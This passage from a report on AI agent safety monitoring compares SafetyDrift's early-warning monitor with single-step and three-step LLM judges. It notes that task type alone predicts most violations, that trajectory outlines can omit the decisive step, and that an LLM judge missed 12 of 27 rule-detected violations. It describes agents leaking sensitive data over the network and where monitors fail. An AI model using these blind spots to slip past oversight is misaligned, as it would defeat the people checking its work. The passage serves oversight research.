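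The chances depend strongly on the type of task, so the monitor uses a separate table for each type. In research and communication tasks, an agent at mild risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from any risk level.

On 72 test runs, the monitor compared as follows with a language model that judged single steps:

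| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge with three steps of context | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, but the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's counts for all 357 runs, every communication run and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of runs of the other types. Flagging every run of those two types, without reading any steps, would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). SafetyDrift's lead over the judges may therefore come mostly from knowing the type of task.

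In SafetyDrift, an agent reaches "violated" when it has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network. An ordinary monitor that carries state forward can detect this when it happens, and SafetyDrift adds a warning beforehand. SafetyDrift's labels depend mainly on which tool the agent used, so an email can count as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive from it. The runs took place in simulated environments and had between 2 and 25 steps, so the warning times may not carry over to much longer runs.

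### A second check over the whole run

A final reviewer can read an outline of all the segments and ask what the agent was working toward. This most directly addresses the problem OpenAI describes, because nobody has to specify the bad outcome beforehand. OpenAI's monitor reads the trajectory itself, so it has the details an outline leaves out, but it has to read much more.

An outline of the trajectory can omit the step that matters, as RCTA's segment summaries often did. If the outline were just "adjusted network priorities" repeated eight times, the final reviewer would miss the emergency network's shortfall. Giving the reviewer running totals and the agent's stated reasons alongside the summaries would help.

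Even a reviewer with all the evidence can fail to apply a rule to it. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested a language model as a judge on 27 safety violations that fixed rules had detected in agents' logs. With the full transcript, the judge missed 12 of them. With the complete server logs added, it still missed the same 12 and wrongly flagged two more of 50 clean runs. The rules' own score is perfect by design, since they were used to select the violations. Still, it makes sense to check such rules with a program and ask the final reviewer only about the purpose of the run.
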